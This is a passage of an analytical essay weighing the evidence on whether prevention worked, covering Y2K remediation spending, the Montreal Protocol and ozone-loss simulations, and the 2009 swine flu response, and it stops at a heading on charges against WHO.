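Quiggin thinks that most organisations should have followed a policy of fix on failure, which means repairing faults when they appear instead of searching for them beforehand. He made an exception for a few critical systems. His main evidence comes from 1999, when many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year and their accounting software was handling the new date. Some of them had prepared badly. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004), the working paper behind his article, cites Gartner's forecast that 35% of failures would come during 1999, 10% on 1 January and 55% during the rest of 2000. On those figures, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999. Quiggin knew of no failure in a critical system during 1999, so the same ratio would predict none in 2000.

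This is a clever argument, but accounting software is a poor guide to machinery. A program that works with future dates will reach the year 2000 early, whereas a controller that reads only today's date cannot fail until the day comes, unless someone changes its clock. Quiggin also argues that no competent designer would make a device depend on the date, because it loses track of the date when its battery runs out. That sounds right for a lift, but it did not hold for three of Kraft's controllers.

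He also argues that every leap year since the 1960s must have produced date errors, and that they cannot have mattered much because nobody heard about them. Thomas quotes an account of one that did matter. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of the year, the control system at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, got zero where it needed a positive number, and shut everything down. The shutdown damaged equipment and delayed production. (The account puts the plant in Western Australia and, a few lines later, in New Zealand, so the details may not be reliable.) Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard in time to override the same fault by hand. Few people outside the industry can have heard about the failure, but it cost the company a lot of money.

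A bigger difficulty is that the argument applies only late in the repair effort. Quiggin says the evidence was sufficient early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. Brown and Campbell estimate that the United States spent about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999, out of a total of about $100 billion. A government that accepted Quiggin's argument in mid-1999 could have prevented perhaps $15 billion of that spending. The rest had already been spent, and condemning it on evidence that did not yet exist would be judging it in hindsight.

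Fixing on failure, or repairing systems only after they broke, worked for many firms. Surveys before the rollover found that over 70% of American companies had already experienced Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public noticed. Brown and Campbell likewise say that most firms had had some failures by November 1999 and that these were temporary and fixable. Small businesses had worried officials because so many had done little to prepare, but they reported few problems in January. Quiggin infers that they repaired what broke.

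Many of them were also using software that its maker had already repaired, so their experience does not show what would have happened if nobody had acted. Cases where a repair was available but not installed are better evidence. CyberCash, which made software for processing card payments, offered merchants a free upgrade. According to the Senate committee, some merchants did not install it, and their customers' cards were charged more than once for the same purchase. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings that had not received an upgrade from the manufacturer. These cases allow an unusually clean comparison with users who had the repair, since the product was otherwise the same. They show that the fault was real, that the repair worked, and that, at least in these cases, people could fix the harm in a few days.

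Large organisations could not rely on last-minute repairs. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, agreed that many people had managed well with ad hoc repairs at the end. But the major banks had needed several years to fix their millions of lines of code. If a bank's main system had failed on 1 January, its programmers could not have searched all that code before customers wanted their money.

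The Down's syndrome case shows another weakness in the policy. The pathology system kept producing results that looked normal, so for months nobody knew it needed fixing, whereas a shopkeeper knows at once when a cash register stops working. Quiggin's exception probably would not have covered the pathology system. He reserves it for systems that must respond continuously to new information, such as an aircraft's onboard navigation, but a laboratory can calculate a screening result an hour late without hurting anyone. A better exception would include any system that could harm people without its users noticing.

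### Italy, Bulgaria and the price of waiting

Italy became the test case because many people expected it to fail. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999. In September, the Senate committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in Italy, China and Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. When the Cooperation Center forecast only limited trouble, an analyst quoted in Computerworld's *Report Y2K glitches likely impact limited* said it was "ridiculous" to think that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready. A court in Bari accidentally erased its 1999 data, courthouse systems failed in Naples and Venice, and Telecom Italia had billing errors. The United States had similar problems, and Quiggin concludes that Italy got the same result with a fraction of the effort.

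The size of that fraction is disputed. Thomas quotes figures from an appendix to the Cooperation Center's report, which used IDC's data to estimate 1999 spending at $34 billion in the United States and $2.5 billion in Italy. The Center divided these by the number of telephone lines, a rough proxy for how much technology each country had to repair, and got about $195 a line for the United States and $97 for Italy. The division is correct to within a few dollars. On this measure Italy spent half as much per line as the United States, so it hardly ignored the problem.

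But those figures cover only 1999, when Italy was catching up and American firms had already been spending for years, so they make Italy look more diligent than it was. IDC's estimate of all American spending, $134 billion, is about $780 a line. If Italy spent nothing before 1999, the United States spent eight times as much per line. The true ratio is presumably between two and eight.

Italy also got more for its money because tools had become far cheaper and manufacturers could sell Italians products they had already corrected for American customers. The Cooperation Center notes that late starters did not have to repeat others' tests. Multinational companies repaired their own sites abroad. The Senate committee adds that most fixes outside the United States were temporary clock rollbacks, which cost little and would hardly show up in a survey of spending.

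Quiggin has two replies. The first is that Italy could not have borrowed the results if safety required people to check vast numbers of individual devices. The second is that if Italy could borrow them, Australia should have done the same. The first reply overlooks that many factories own the same model of controller, so one test can serve them all, but it does count against officials who told every organisation to check everything for itself.

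His second reply, that somebody had to go first but it did not have to be Australia, is harder to answer. The best defence of starting early is that nobody knew the price of repairs would fall. The forecast in 1996 was that it would rise above $4 a line of code by 1998 as programmers became scarce, and a country that waited might have found none left to hire.

A country that did almost nothing would be a better comparison. Bulgaria ranks last of 50 countries on the Center's spending index, at $2 a line, and the Senate committee's only entry for it is that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight. Bulgaria repaired very few computers, but it also depended on them less. *Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000) adds that people in eastern Europe were more used to coping when things went wrong. (Robin Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, which had campaigned for repairs in Britain and had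 advised travellers to avoid Italy.) Italy relied more on computers but repaired many of them, so neither country shows what would have happened to a computerised economy that left its software alone.

Counting reported failures can't settle whether the repairs were needed, because many failures went unreported. Thirty-two governments, including those of Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. According to Deseret News, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, told colleagues that people overseas had been too embarrassed to admit their problems. People could hide a small failure such as a wrong invoice, but not a national blackout, so the absence of large disasters in Italy and eastern Europe is solid evidence that cheap, late repairs were enough to avoid them.

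### Who would have taken the blame

Quiggin argues that organisations overspent because blame was one-sided. A manager who proposed fixing faults as they appeared might save the employer some money but would be blamed if anything important broke, while one who proposed checking everything ran no such risk, because an uneventful January could always be presented as a success. The threat of lawsuits added to the pressure to check everything, since jurors could easily understand the fault and a company that had known about it and done nothing would almost certainly have lost.

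Some of the best evidence of unnecessary Y2K spending comes from Thomas, who defends the repair programme. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients to get all their critical systems certified so that the auditors could approve the accounts. Some suppliers took advantage of this by refusing to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to buy replacements they did not need.

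These incentives make waste likely, but we can't infer from them how much there was. A doctor who orders tests for fear of being sued will sometimes order one the patient needs. Quiggin also claims that only English-speaking countries mounted a large, systematic response, partly because their courts made inaction so risky. Yet Sweden ranks first in the Cooperation Center's index at $318 a line, well above the United States.

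Tabarrok complained that nobody rewards politicians for preventing a disaster. Managers before 2000 faced almost the opposite problem, and I think the deadline explains much of the difference.

 Everyone knew when the failures were due, and an angry customer could trace each one to a particular firm.

### How Y2K became a joke

Quiggin's working paper cites a survey from 2000 in which 63% of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers called Y2K mostly hype. He also sampled 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K, and more than 100 treated it as either a baseless scare or the cause of a boom in equipment sales.

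Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology at Purdue University, has spent years arguing against the memory of Y2K as a joke. In his dissertation, *Approaching Midnight* (2023), he objects to the "condescension of hindsight" that reduces Y2K to a panic about technology, and describes the work that went into avoiding a calamity. In a 2024 radio interview, KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't*, he said that people who do what a crisis requires often find that others remember the crisis as a joke.

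The predictions help explain why Y2K became a joke. Omnia's *How the End of the World Came and Went—and Came Back Again*, an article about Loeb's research, recalls predictions of nuclear disasters and planes falling from the sky. Officials could sound almost as dramatic. Shortly after the rollover, Koskinen said that the world as we knew it would have ended if everyone had stopped work two years earlier. Compared with such claims, a few hundred misdated bills and a hospital computer that got a woman's age wrong seem trivial.

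Someone who dismisses Y2K only because January 2000 was quiet overlooks the possibility that the repairs kept it quiet, which is the prevention paradox. Quiggin avoids this mistake by looking for places and periods with fewer repairs. Loeb's explanation also has a limit, because a small business that paid a consultant to inspect equipment with no clock in it could reasonably call the advice a joke, even if repairs at banks had done a lot of good.

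### Which repairs were worth the money

Thomas and Quiggin agree more than they appear to. Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat. Quiggin agrees, in his blog post *Y2K*, written twenty-five years after the event, and in his replies to readers there, that large organisations with critical, date-dependent systems had a serious problem and that their repairs succeeded. They still disagree about everything else that organisations checked, repaired or threw away.

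The evidence supports the money that banks, card companies and government payment offices spent on their main software. Tests had shown that the faults were real, and these organisations could not have repaired so much code after a failure. The evidence also supports checking medical software and anything else that could harm people without anyone noticing, and testing industrial controllers where a fault could injure someone or ruin a product. Installing free upgrades was also worthwhile.

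Checking every device in an ordinary office had little justification. Quiggin sat on the board of a government organisation that mostly produced reports, and the official advice it received covered even its microwave ovens. A programmer who replied to his post remembered completing a compliance report for a calculator program that never used the date. The evidence also doesn't support replacing equipment merely because a supplier refused to certify it, or urging small firms with simple systems to hire experts.

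The search for faulty chips is harder to judge, because the case for it weakened as test results came in. When experts expected 2–3% of chips to fail, a wide search was reasonable, even though most of it would find nothing. Guenier compares the spending to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying when the house does not burn down. The comparison is fair for 1998, but people can pay too much for insurance, and Guenier concedes that companies perhaps spent too much. By the last months of 1999, tests had shown that the risk from chips was tiny, yet he knew of no major organisation that had scaled down its project as it learned more.

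Nobody knows how much of the hundreds of billions spent went to useful work. The Senate committee judged that the whole effort was justified, and Quiggin judged that most of it was wasted, but neither had an audit to support the judgment. Australia accounted for its A$12 billion in a 17-page report that did not analyze costs and benefits.

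## The ozone layer, where the prevented harm can be estimated

Atmospheric scientists can estimate what would have happened to the ozone layer if governments had not agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals that were destroying it. Nobody can do the same for Y2K, because a simulation would need millions of unrepaired programs, most of which no longer exist. One weakness of the ozone estimate is that it depends on how much of those chemicals people would have kept making.

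### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in refrigerators in the 1930s and later in spray cans, foams and solvents. Manufacturers liked them because they do not burn, poison people or react with much else. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they eventually drift up past most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine.

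The chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen. In the second, a free oxygen atom removes the captured oxygen atom from the chlorine. The chlorine atom can then repeat the cycle thousands of times, destroying more ozone, before it ends up in a more stable compound.

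The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected the predicted ozone loss. Seven years later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley was thinning sharply every spring. Satellite instruments showed that the thinning covered all of Antarctica. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure. The "ozone hole" is the area with less than 220 units, and nobody had observed a level that low before 1979. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest reading of the year was 194 units in 1979, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

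Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. The research flights that tied it to chlorine were taking place in the same weeks. The treaty initially set moderate limits, requiring rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the treaty with amendments in 1990 and 1992, which required rich countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

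Some of the replacements were also harmful. Manufacturers first turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still deplete ozone, though less, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to cut HFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. It would be wrong to count this as a benefit of the original treaty, because the amendment corrects a side effect of the replacements.

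### The loss estimate that fell before the hole appeared

Between the first warning and the discovery of the hole, official estimates of future ozone loss rose and then fell. In 1976 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, estimated that continued use of CFCs and similar chemicals would eventually destroy 7.5% of the world's ozone. Its next report more than doubled the figure to 16.5%, with half of the loss expected within thirty years (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*, Physics Today). By 1982 the Council's estimate was back below 10%, and by 1984 it was down to a few per cent. The estimates changed so much largely because laboratories kept revising the rates at which the gases react.

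The lowest ozone reading over Antarctica fell to 173 Dobson units in 1982 and 154 in 1983. NASA's satellite recorded these values, but its software flagged readings below 180 as probable errors, and the scientists responsible had not yet confirmed that the low values were real. They had little reason to expect such readings, because theory predicted a loss of only a few per cent over many decades.

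The hole came from reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which the modellers had left out. They had included reactions between gases, which mattered most about 40 kilometres up. In the dark Antarctic winter, the lower stratosphere becomes cold enough for clouds to form. Stable compounds that store chlorine react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy most of the ozone at that height within weeks. Molina and Rowland had been right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but no one had predicted where the damage would be greatest.

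An official reading the 1984 report had good reason to worry less than in 1979. The new figure was based on better measurements, and ignoring it because it was reassuring would have been as bad as ignoring the 1979 figure because it was alarming. But she should not have become much more confident in the estimates, because one that goes from 7.5% to 16.5% and then to a few per cent within eight years is likely to change again. A British government report had already said, when the figure was at its highest, that scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such estimates to mean much, and that objection applied equally to the low figure.

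The doubt matters because an unlikely but large loss can account for much of the expected loss. Suppose the official thought there was a 90% chance that the models were roughly complete and the loss would be 3%, and a 10% chance that they lacked something important and the loss would be 20%. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.7%, and over two-fifths of it comes from the unlikely case. A better measurement of a reaction already in the model would change the 3% estimate but not the 20% estimate.

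These numbers are invented, and anyone can defend any precaution by saying that the models may have missed something. What they missed might also have protected the ozone. But the models could have overestimated the loss by at most 3 percentage points, and they could have underestimated it by more. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so waiting to fix the problem until it appeared, which worked for many firms in January 2000, would have meant living with the damage for most of a lifetime. The 1984 estimate was a fair reason to postpone expensive cuts, but a poor reason to stop looking for substitutes or to treat strange readings from Antarctica as instrument errors.

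None of this vindicates the people who had preferred the 16.5% figure, since they were relying on models with the same gap.

### Simulating a world without the treaty

To simulate a world in which CFCs and related chemicals were never regulated, researchers assume how much would have been produced each year and estimate how much would have reached the air. A computer model then calculates how the gases move through a three-dimensional atmosphere and react at each height. It uses the resulting ozone loss to update temperatures and winds, because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. As ozone is lost, the stratosphere cools and the winds change, which in turn alters the chemistry.

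The researchers also run the model with actual emissions and compare the results with measurements. If the model cannot reproduce the real Antarctic ozone hole, there is no basis for trusting its description of a larger one. Some steps in the estimate are much easier to check than others.

| Step in the simulation | What researchers can check it against |
|---|---|
| Production of CFCs without a treaty | Records from before 1987 only |
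| Amount of chlorine in the stratosphere | Air samples and satellite measurements |
| Loss of ozone | Laboratory reaction rates and the observed hole |
| Ultraviolet light at the ground | Instruments at the surface |
| Harm to plants and people | Experiments and medical records, at much smaller increases in ultraviolet light |

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, assumed that CFC production grew by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The ozone hole over Antarctica lasted all year instead of only in spring, and the Arctic also suffered severe losses.

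In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing by 2058. Air over the tropics was rising faster and cooling, until it was cold enough for the same kind of surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Newman and colleagues calculated that by 2060 the radiation that burns skin would have more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

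The simulated 17% loss for 2020 is close to the 16.5% in the Research Council's second report only by coincidence, so it does not show that the Council was right. The Council estimated the eventual loss, using chemistry that left out the polar clouds. The simulation included those clouds, and its loss was still growing fast in 2020.

*It's official*, a review on the geology blog all-geo, points out that the simulation left out the sea warming that the extra CFCs would have caused as greenhouse gases. The simulation also did not fully account for the chemical effects of more ultraviolet light in the lower atmosphere. The reviewer still thought the main result was clear. That seems right for the large ozone losses, which follow from a great deal of chlorine and well-measured chemistry. The date of the tropical collapse is less certain because it depends on small changes in temperature and wind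 several decades into the run.

A later simulation included the effects on forests and soils. Strong ultraviolet light stunts plants, so they take up less carbon dioxide. Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, estimated that without the treaty, the lost plant growth would have left an extra 115–235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2080–2099. By 2021, the total rise since the start of the industrial age was about 135 parts per million. The extra carbon dioxide would have added 0.5–1.0°C of warming.

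The ranges are wide because nobody knows how much such intense ultraviolet light would slow plant growth. Young and colleagues modelled several strengths of this effect and found that plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon. Even that range may be too narrow, since plants could adapt, or hardier species could replace the ones that suffered. The project also assumed, like the 2009 simulation, that CFC use would rise 3% a year, according to *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*, an announcement from the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology. Agreement between the two simulations is therefore not evidence that the 3% figure is right.

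### Evidence that the ozone layer is recovering

If chlorine caused the hole, removing chlorine should shrink it, and scientists can test this in the real atmosphere. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000. Since then it has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's news release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

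The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of whether the treaty is working, because weather changes it a great deal from one year to the next. A cold spring with steady winds around the pole produces a larger hole than a warmer spring does, whatever the long-term trend in chlorine. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone shortfall of 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. In 2026 the winds around the pole were unusually strong, and the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring.

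Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2025 by looking at the pattern of the change as well as its size. They used simulations to work out how falling chlorine and rising greenhouse gases should each change Antarctic ozone at each height and in each month. They also estimated the patterns that natural variation alone could produce. A run of mild springs might raise total ozone, but it is unlikely to raise it at the same heights and in the same months that chlorine had depleted it. The observed pattern matched the one for falling chlorine, and Wang reports with 95% confidence, in *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, that it is unlikely to come from natural variation alone.

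Researchers had seen signs of recovery before, but Solomon told MIT News that this was the first study to quantify confidence in it. The 95% is the confidence that natural variation alone does not explain the recovery. It is not the share of the recovery due to the treaty, and the study did not test the simulated losses of the 2050s. The result does support the most important part of the counterfactual, that the amount of chlorine controls the long-term depth of the hole.

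Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, offered a more modest counterfactual for 2026. The hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its largest, and he said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or about a tenth to a fifth, if the chemicals were still at their 2000 level (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade, but long-term recovery*, 2026). This estimate is less dramatic than a world without ozone but much easier to defend, because scientists observed the atmosphere at the 2000 level and do not need to guess how much more CFC people would have made.

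Recovery is slow and not complete everywhere. Some studies have found that ozone in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions kept declining after 1998, probably because of changes in circulation, though researchers disagree about the size of the decline. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme assess the evidence every four years. In 2022 their panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to the treaty. More recent estimates put full recovery in the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) attributes a possible delay of up to ten years to spacecraft debris and leaks of feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products. The panel has issued an executive summary of its 2026 assessment, and the main report is due at the end of the year,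 according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

### Claims that the threat was invented

In 2022 the American conservative commentator Matt Walsh asked his Twitter followers whether they remembered being told for years to panic about the ozone hole, until everyone suddenly stopped talking about it. He was suggesting that the scare was unfounded. The critic who mocked the old ozone warnings to Tabarrok had made much the same argument.

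Many people replied to Walsh that the talk had died down because governments had banned the chemicals. This is a good answer, but newspapers lose interest in both false alarms and solved problems, so the evidence for it has to come from measurements. People observed the harm, a hole in the ozone layer, before the treaty took effect, and the hole stopped growing when levels of the chemicals stopped rising.

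Walsh was wrong that nobody mentions the ozone hole, but some replies were also wrong to say that it had gone. It still opens every spring, and at its 2026 peak it was about 90% as large as the record of 2000. So far, the treaty's main benefit has been to prevent a much worse hole and large ozone losses over inhabited regions.

An older objection was that the hole was real but people had not caused it. In the early 1990s Dixy Lee Ray, a former governor of Washington State, argued that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs did. That may be true of the lower atmosphere, but volcanic chlorine dissolves easily in water, and rain washes most of it out before it can reach the stratosphere. Satellite measurements later contradicted Ray's claim by showing hydrogen fluoride building up in the stratosphere alongside the chlorine. CFCs contain both fluorine and chlorine, and no natural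 source could supply that much fluorine at that height.

### Whether industry would have switched anyway

A more serious objection to the 3% growth is that firms might have replaced CFCs without a treaty, since doing so turned out to be cheaper than CFC makers had warned. American shoppers, for example, began avoiding CFC sprays after 1974, and manufacturers found that hydrocarbon gases and simple pumps worked well and cost less. Electronics firms later found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based products or stop cleaning them. If the whole industry had been moving away from CFCs anyway, the unregulated world in the simulations would never have existed.

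In the spray can example, people gave up the cans because of the warning. If Molina and Rowland had stayed silent, shoppers would have had no reason to avoid a propellant that was safe to breathe and did not catch fire. The example may therefore reduce the credit due to the treaty, but it adds to the credit due to the warning, which had begun to reduce the harm it predicted before any government acted.

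The switch away from CFCs in sprays did not spread to other uses by itself. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974, then grew again in the 1980s as demand rose for refrigerators, air conditioning and foam. DuPont, the largest producer, suspended its research on substitutes around 1980 because the likely replacement in refrigerators would cost several times as much and customers had no reason to pay more. It resumed the research when regulation looked likely. A refrigerator maker that switched alone would have paid the whole cost and received almost none of the benefit, which everyone on Earth shares.

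Events after the ban support the same conclusion. Emissions of CFC-11, once a common ingredient of insulating foam, rose again after 2012, although the treaty had ended its legal production for such uses. Investigators traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam factories were illegally buying CFC-11 because it was cheap, even though substitutes had been on sale for two decades.

The long life of CFCs also means that a partial switch would not have been enough. In the mid-1980s the amount of CFC-12, the main refrigerant, in the air was rising by about 4% a year. Natural processes destroy about 1% of it a year, so emissions must have been adding about 5%. Stopping the rise required cutting emissions by about four-fifths, to match the 1% destroyed. Cutting them by half, as the original treaty required for production, would still have left the amount growing by about 1.5% a year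 at first. Voluntary action by industry would therefore have solved the problem only if nearly all of it had switched, in nearly every country.

The objection holds for the later dates in the simulations. At 3% a year, production doubles about every 23 years, and by 2060 it would have been more than eight times its 1987 level. It is hard to believe that governments would have allowed this while the ozone above their own cities thinned every year. In Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, Young himself said he hoped that people would never have reached the world he simulated. A late treaty is a more realistic alternative than no treaty. It would have left more chlorine in the air when production stopped and a deeper ozone hole for more years afterwards, but probably no ozone collapse over the tropics.

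Knowing atmospheric chemistry does little to help someone choose among these alternatives. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did and had been naive about the politics. Someone who underestimated how willing governments were to act could also overestimate how long they would have waited without the 1987 agreement.

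### Why this counterfactual is firmer than the one for Y2K

For Y2K, every step is uncertain. Even an investigator who knew exactly which programs had gone unrepaired would have to guess what each fault would do, whether staff would notice it, and how fast they could fix it. For ozone, nearly all the guesswork is in the first step, estimating how much CFC people release. The chemistry that follows is the same in every country and every year, and it does not adapt to problems as people do.

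Harel's test looks for predictions that held until people acted on them. It suits ozone better than it suits a dam, because the hole returns every spring. Scientists have watched it grow as chlorine increased, level off, and begin to recover as chlorine declined, whereas the Y2K date change happened only once. Several countries also measure ozone from the ground and by satellite, while many reports of Y2K failures came from organisations that would have preferred to hide them.

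For Y2K, researchers can compare the United States with Italy and Bulgaria, which prepared less. They have no such comparison for the ozone layer, because there is only one and every country now belongs to the treaty. They have to rely on the model instead, and its results for the far future are only as reliable as the emissions it assumes. But a critic who thinks 3% growth is too high can assume 1%, or a treaty in 2000, then rerun the model and see how much of the predicted harm remains.

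## The 2009 influenza pandemic and the charge of overreaction

The 2009 influenza pandemic killed far fewer people than governments had prepared for, and precautions explain little of the difference. Most people who caught swine flu were ill for a few days, and in many countries the worst had passed before vaccine was widely available. Critics of the response therefore had a better case than the people who mocked the ozone warnings. Some went further and accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of inventing a pandemic to enrich drug companies.

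### From La Gloria to the declaration

Before 2009, planners had mostly prepared for a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. WHO used a scale of six phases to tell governments how close a pandemic was. Phase 4 meant that a new virus was causing community outbreaks, Phase 5 that these outbreaks were occurring in two countries of one WHO region, and Phase 6 that they were also occurring in a second region. The scale measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people.

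WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) follows the decisions almost day by day. An outside committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, wrote it. By 6 April 2009, health officials had found 444 cases of respiratory illness among about 2,600 people in La Gloria, a pig-farming community in Mexico. Two children in southern California had meanwhile caught and recovered from an influenza virus that local laboratories could not identify. On 23 April, Canadian and American laboratories confirmed that patients in Mexico had the same virus as the children.

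The account of the British decisions comes from *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010), an official review by Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales.

| Date in 2009 | Decision | What officials knew about severity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | WHO declares an international emergency but stays at Phase 3 | Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, mostly unconfirmed, and 59 deaths |
| 27 April | WHO moves to Phase 4 and judges that nobody can contain the virus | A day later, WHO still thought it had too little data to assess severity |
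| 29 April | WHO moves to Phase 5, and Britain enlarges its stock of antiviral drugs | Nine countries had 148 confirmed cases, and an infant in Texas had died |
| 15 May | Britain confirms agreements for up to 90 million doses of vaccine | WHO had written that illness outside Mexico tended to be very mild |
| 11 June | WHO moves to Phase 6 and declares a pandemic | WHO called the severity moderate and said most patients recovered fully |

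By 18 May, Mexico had reported 68 deaths among 3,103 confirmed cases, or 2.2%, while the United States had reported 5 among 5,123, or 0.1%. Mexico's rate is close to that of the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 20 million people, and the American rate is close to those of the much milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Both countries had the same virus, but Mexico's total probably left out a great many mild cases, which would make the virus look deadlier than it was. The American rate could also have been too low, because some patients who would later die were still alive when officials counted.

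In May, Christophe Fraser of Imperial College London and colleagues tried to correct for unrecorded cases and estimated that the virus killed about 0.4% of the people it infected in Mexico, with a range of 0.3% to 1.8%. When WHO declared the pandemic, a repeat of 1918 therefore looked unlikely, but nobody could rule out a pandemic several times worse than an ordinary flu season.

### Worst cases and recorded deaths

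Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic included a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible scenario for preparing hospitals and mortuaries. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, or 750,000 deaths in a population of 60 million. A planning paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) calls this combination "relatively unlikely". Another, from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), explains that the figures excluded the effect of antiviral drugs, antibiotics and modern hospital care. The forecast of 750,000 deaths therefore applied only if patients went without this treatment, which no government intended.

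On 16 July 2009, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, gave a new worst case of 65,000 deaths. It assumed that 30% of the population would catch the flu and that 0.35% of those who fell ill would die. By 18 March 2010, Britain had recorded 457 deaths.

The scenario overestimated both how many people would fall ill and the death rate among them. About 800,000 people fell ill, or 1.3% of the population, according to Williams (2010) in the magazine Public Finance, so the scenario was too high by a factor of 23. If 457 of them died, the death rate was about 0.06%, and the scenario's rate was too high by a factor of 6. In *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza*, Donaldson, Rutter and Ellis (2009) estimated an even lower rate for England up to early November, 26 deaths per 100,000 cases, with a range of 11 to 66. Blood tests later showed that many more people had caught the virus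 than the official totals included, so it had spread further and was less deadly than the 800,000 figure suggests.

Officials revised the scenario as they learned more, cutting the worst case from 65,000 deaths to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 on 22 October, one day after Britain began vaccinating. By then the 65,000 figure had been in the headlines for three months.

Counts of deaths worldwide differ even more. WHO recorded about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. In 2012, Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and colleagues estimated that between 151,700 and 575,400 people had died in the virus's first year. Their central estimate was 284,500, about 15 times the confirmed count.

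The two figures measure different things. WHO counted a death only if someone took a sample from the patient, a laboratory found the virus in it, and the country reported the result. At the start of the pandemic, only five national influenza laboratories were active in Africa, and from July 2009 WHO no longer required countries to test and report every case. Dawood and colleagues instead estimated how many people had fallen ill in each part of the world and multiplied this by the share of ill people who die, which they took from a few countries with good records. They raised the result for places where respiratory infections kill more people, and added deaths from heart disease that influenza had brought on. About half of their estimated deaths were in Africa and South-East Asia, where doctors had confirmed very few. The range is wide because each step is uncertain, but 18,500 is certainly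 too low.

Comparing recorded pandemic deaths with estimated seasonal deaths makes the pandemic look milder than it was. StrategicRISK's *An official inquiry finds that the UK was well prepared* states that swine flu had killed fewer people than an average seasonal influenza. But the usual figure for a winter's influenza deaths is a statistical estimate like Dawood's, so it is not comparable with 457 individually recorded deaths. For the United States, Straight Statistics' *Swine Flu deaths* cites a CDC estimate of 12,000 deaths and another study's range of 7,500 to 44,100. It adds that because the victims were unusually young, the years of life lost were between those of a normal year and those of the 1968 pandemic.

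The comparison with Britain's worst case has the same flaw, since the projected 65,000 deaths were meant to include every death. But even if the true British toll was 15 times the recorded one, it would have been under 7,000, about a tenth of the worst case.

### The charge against WHO

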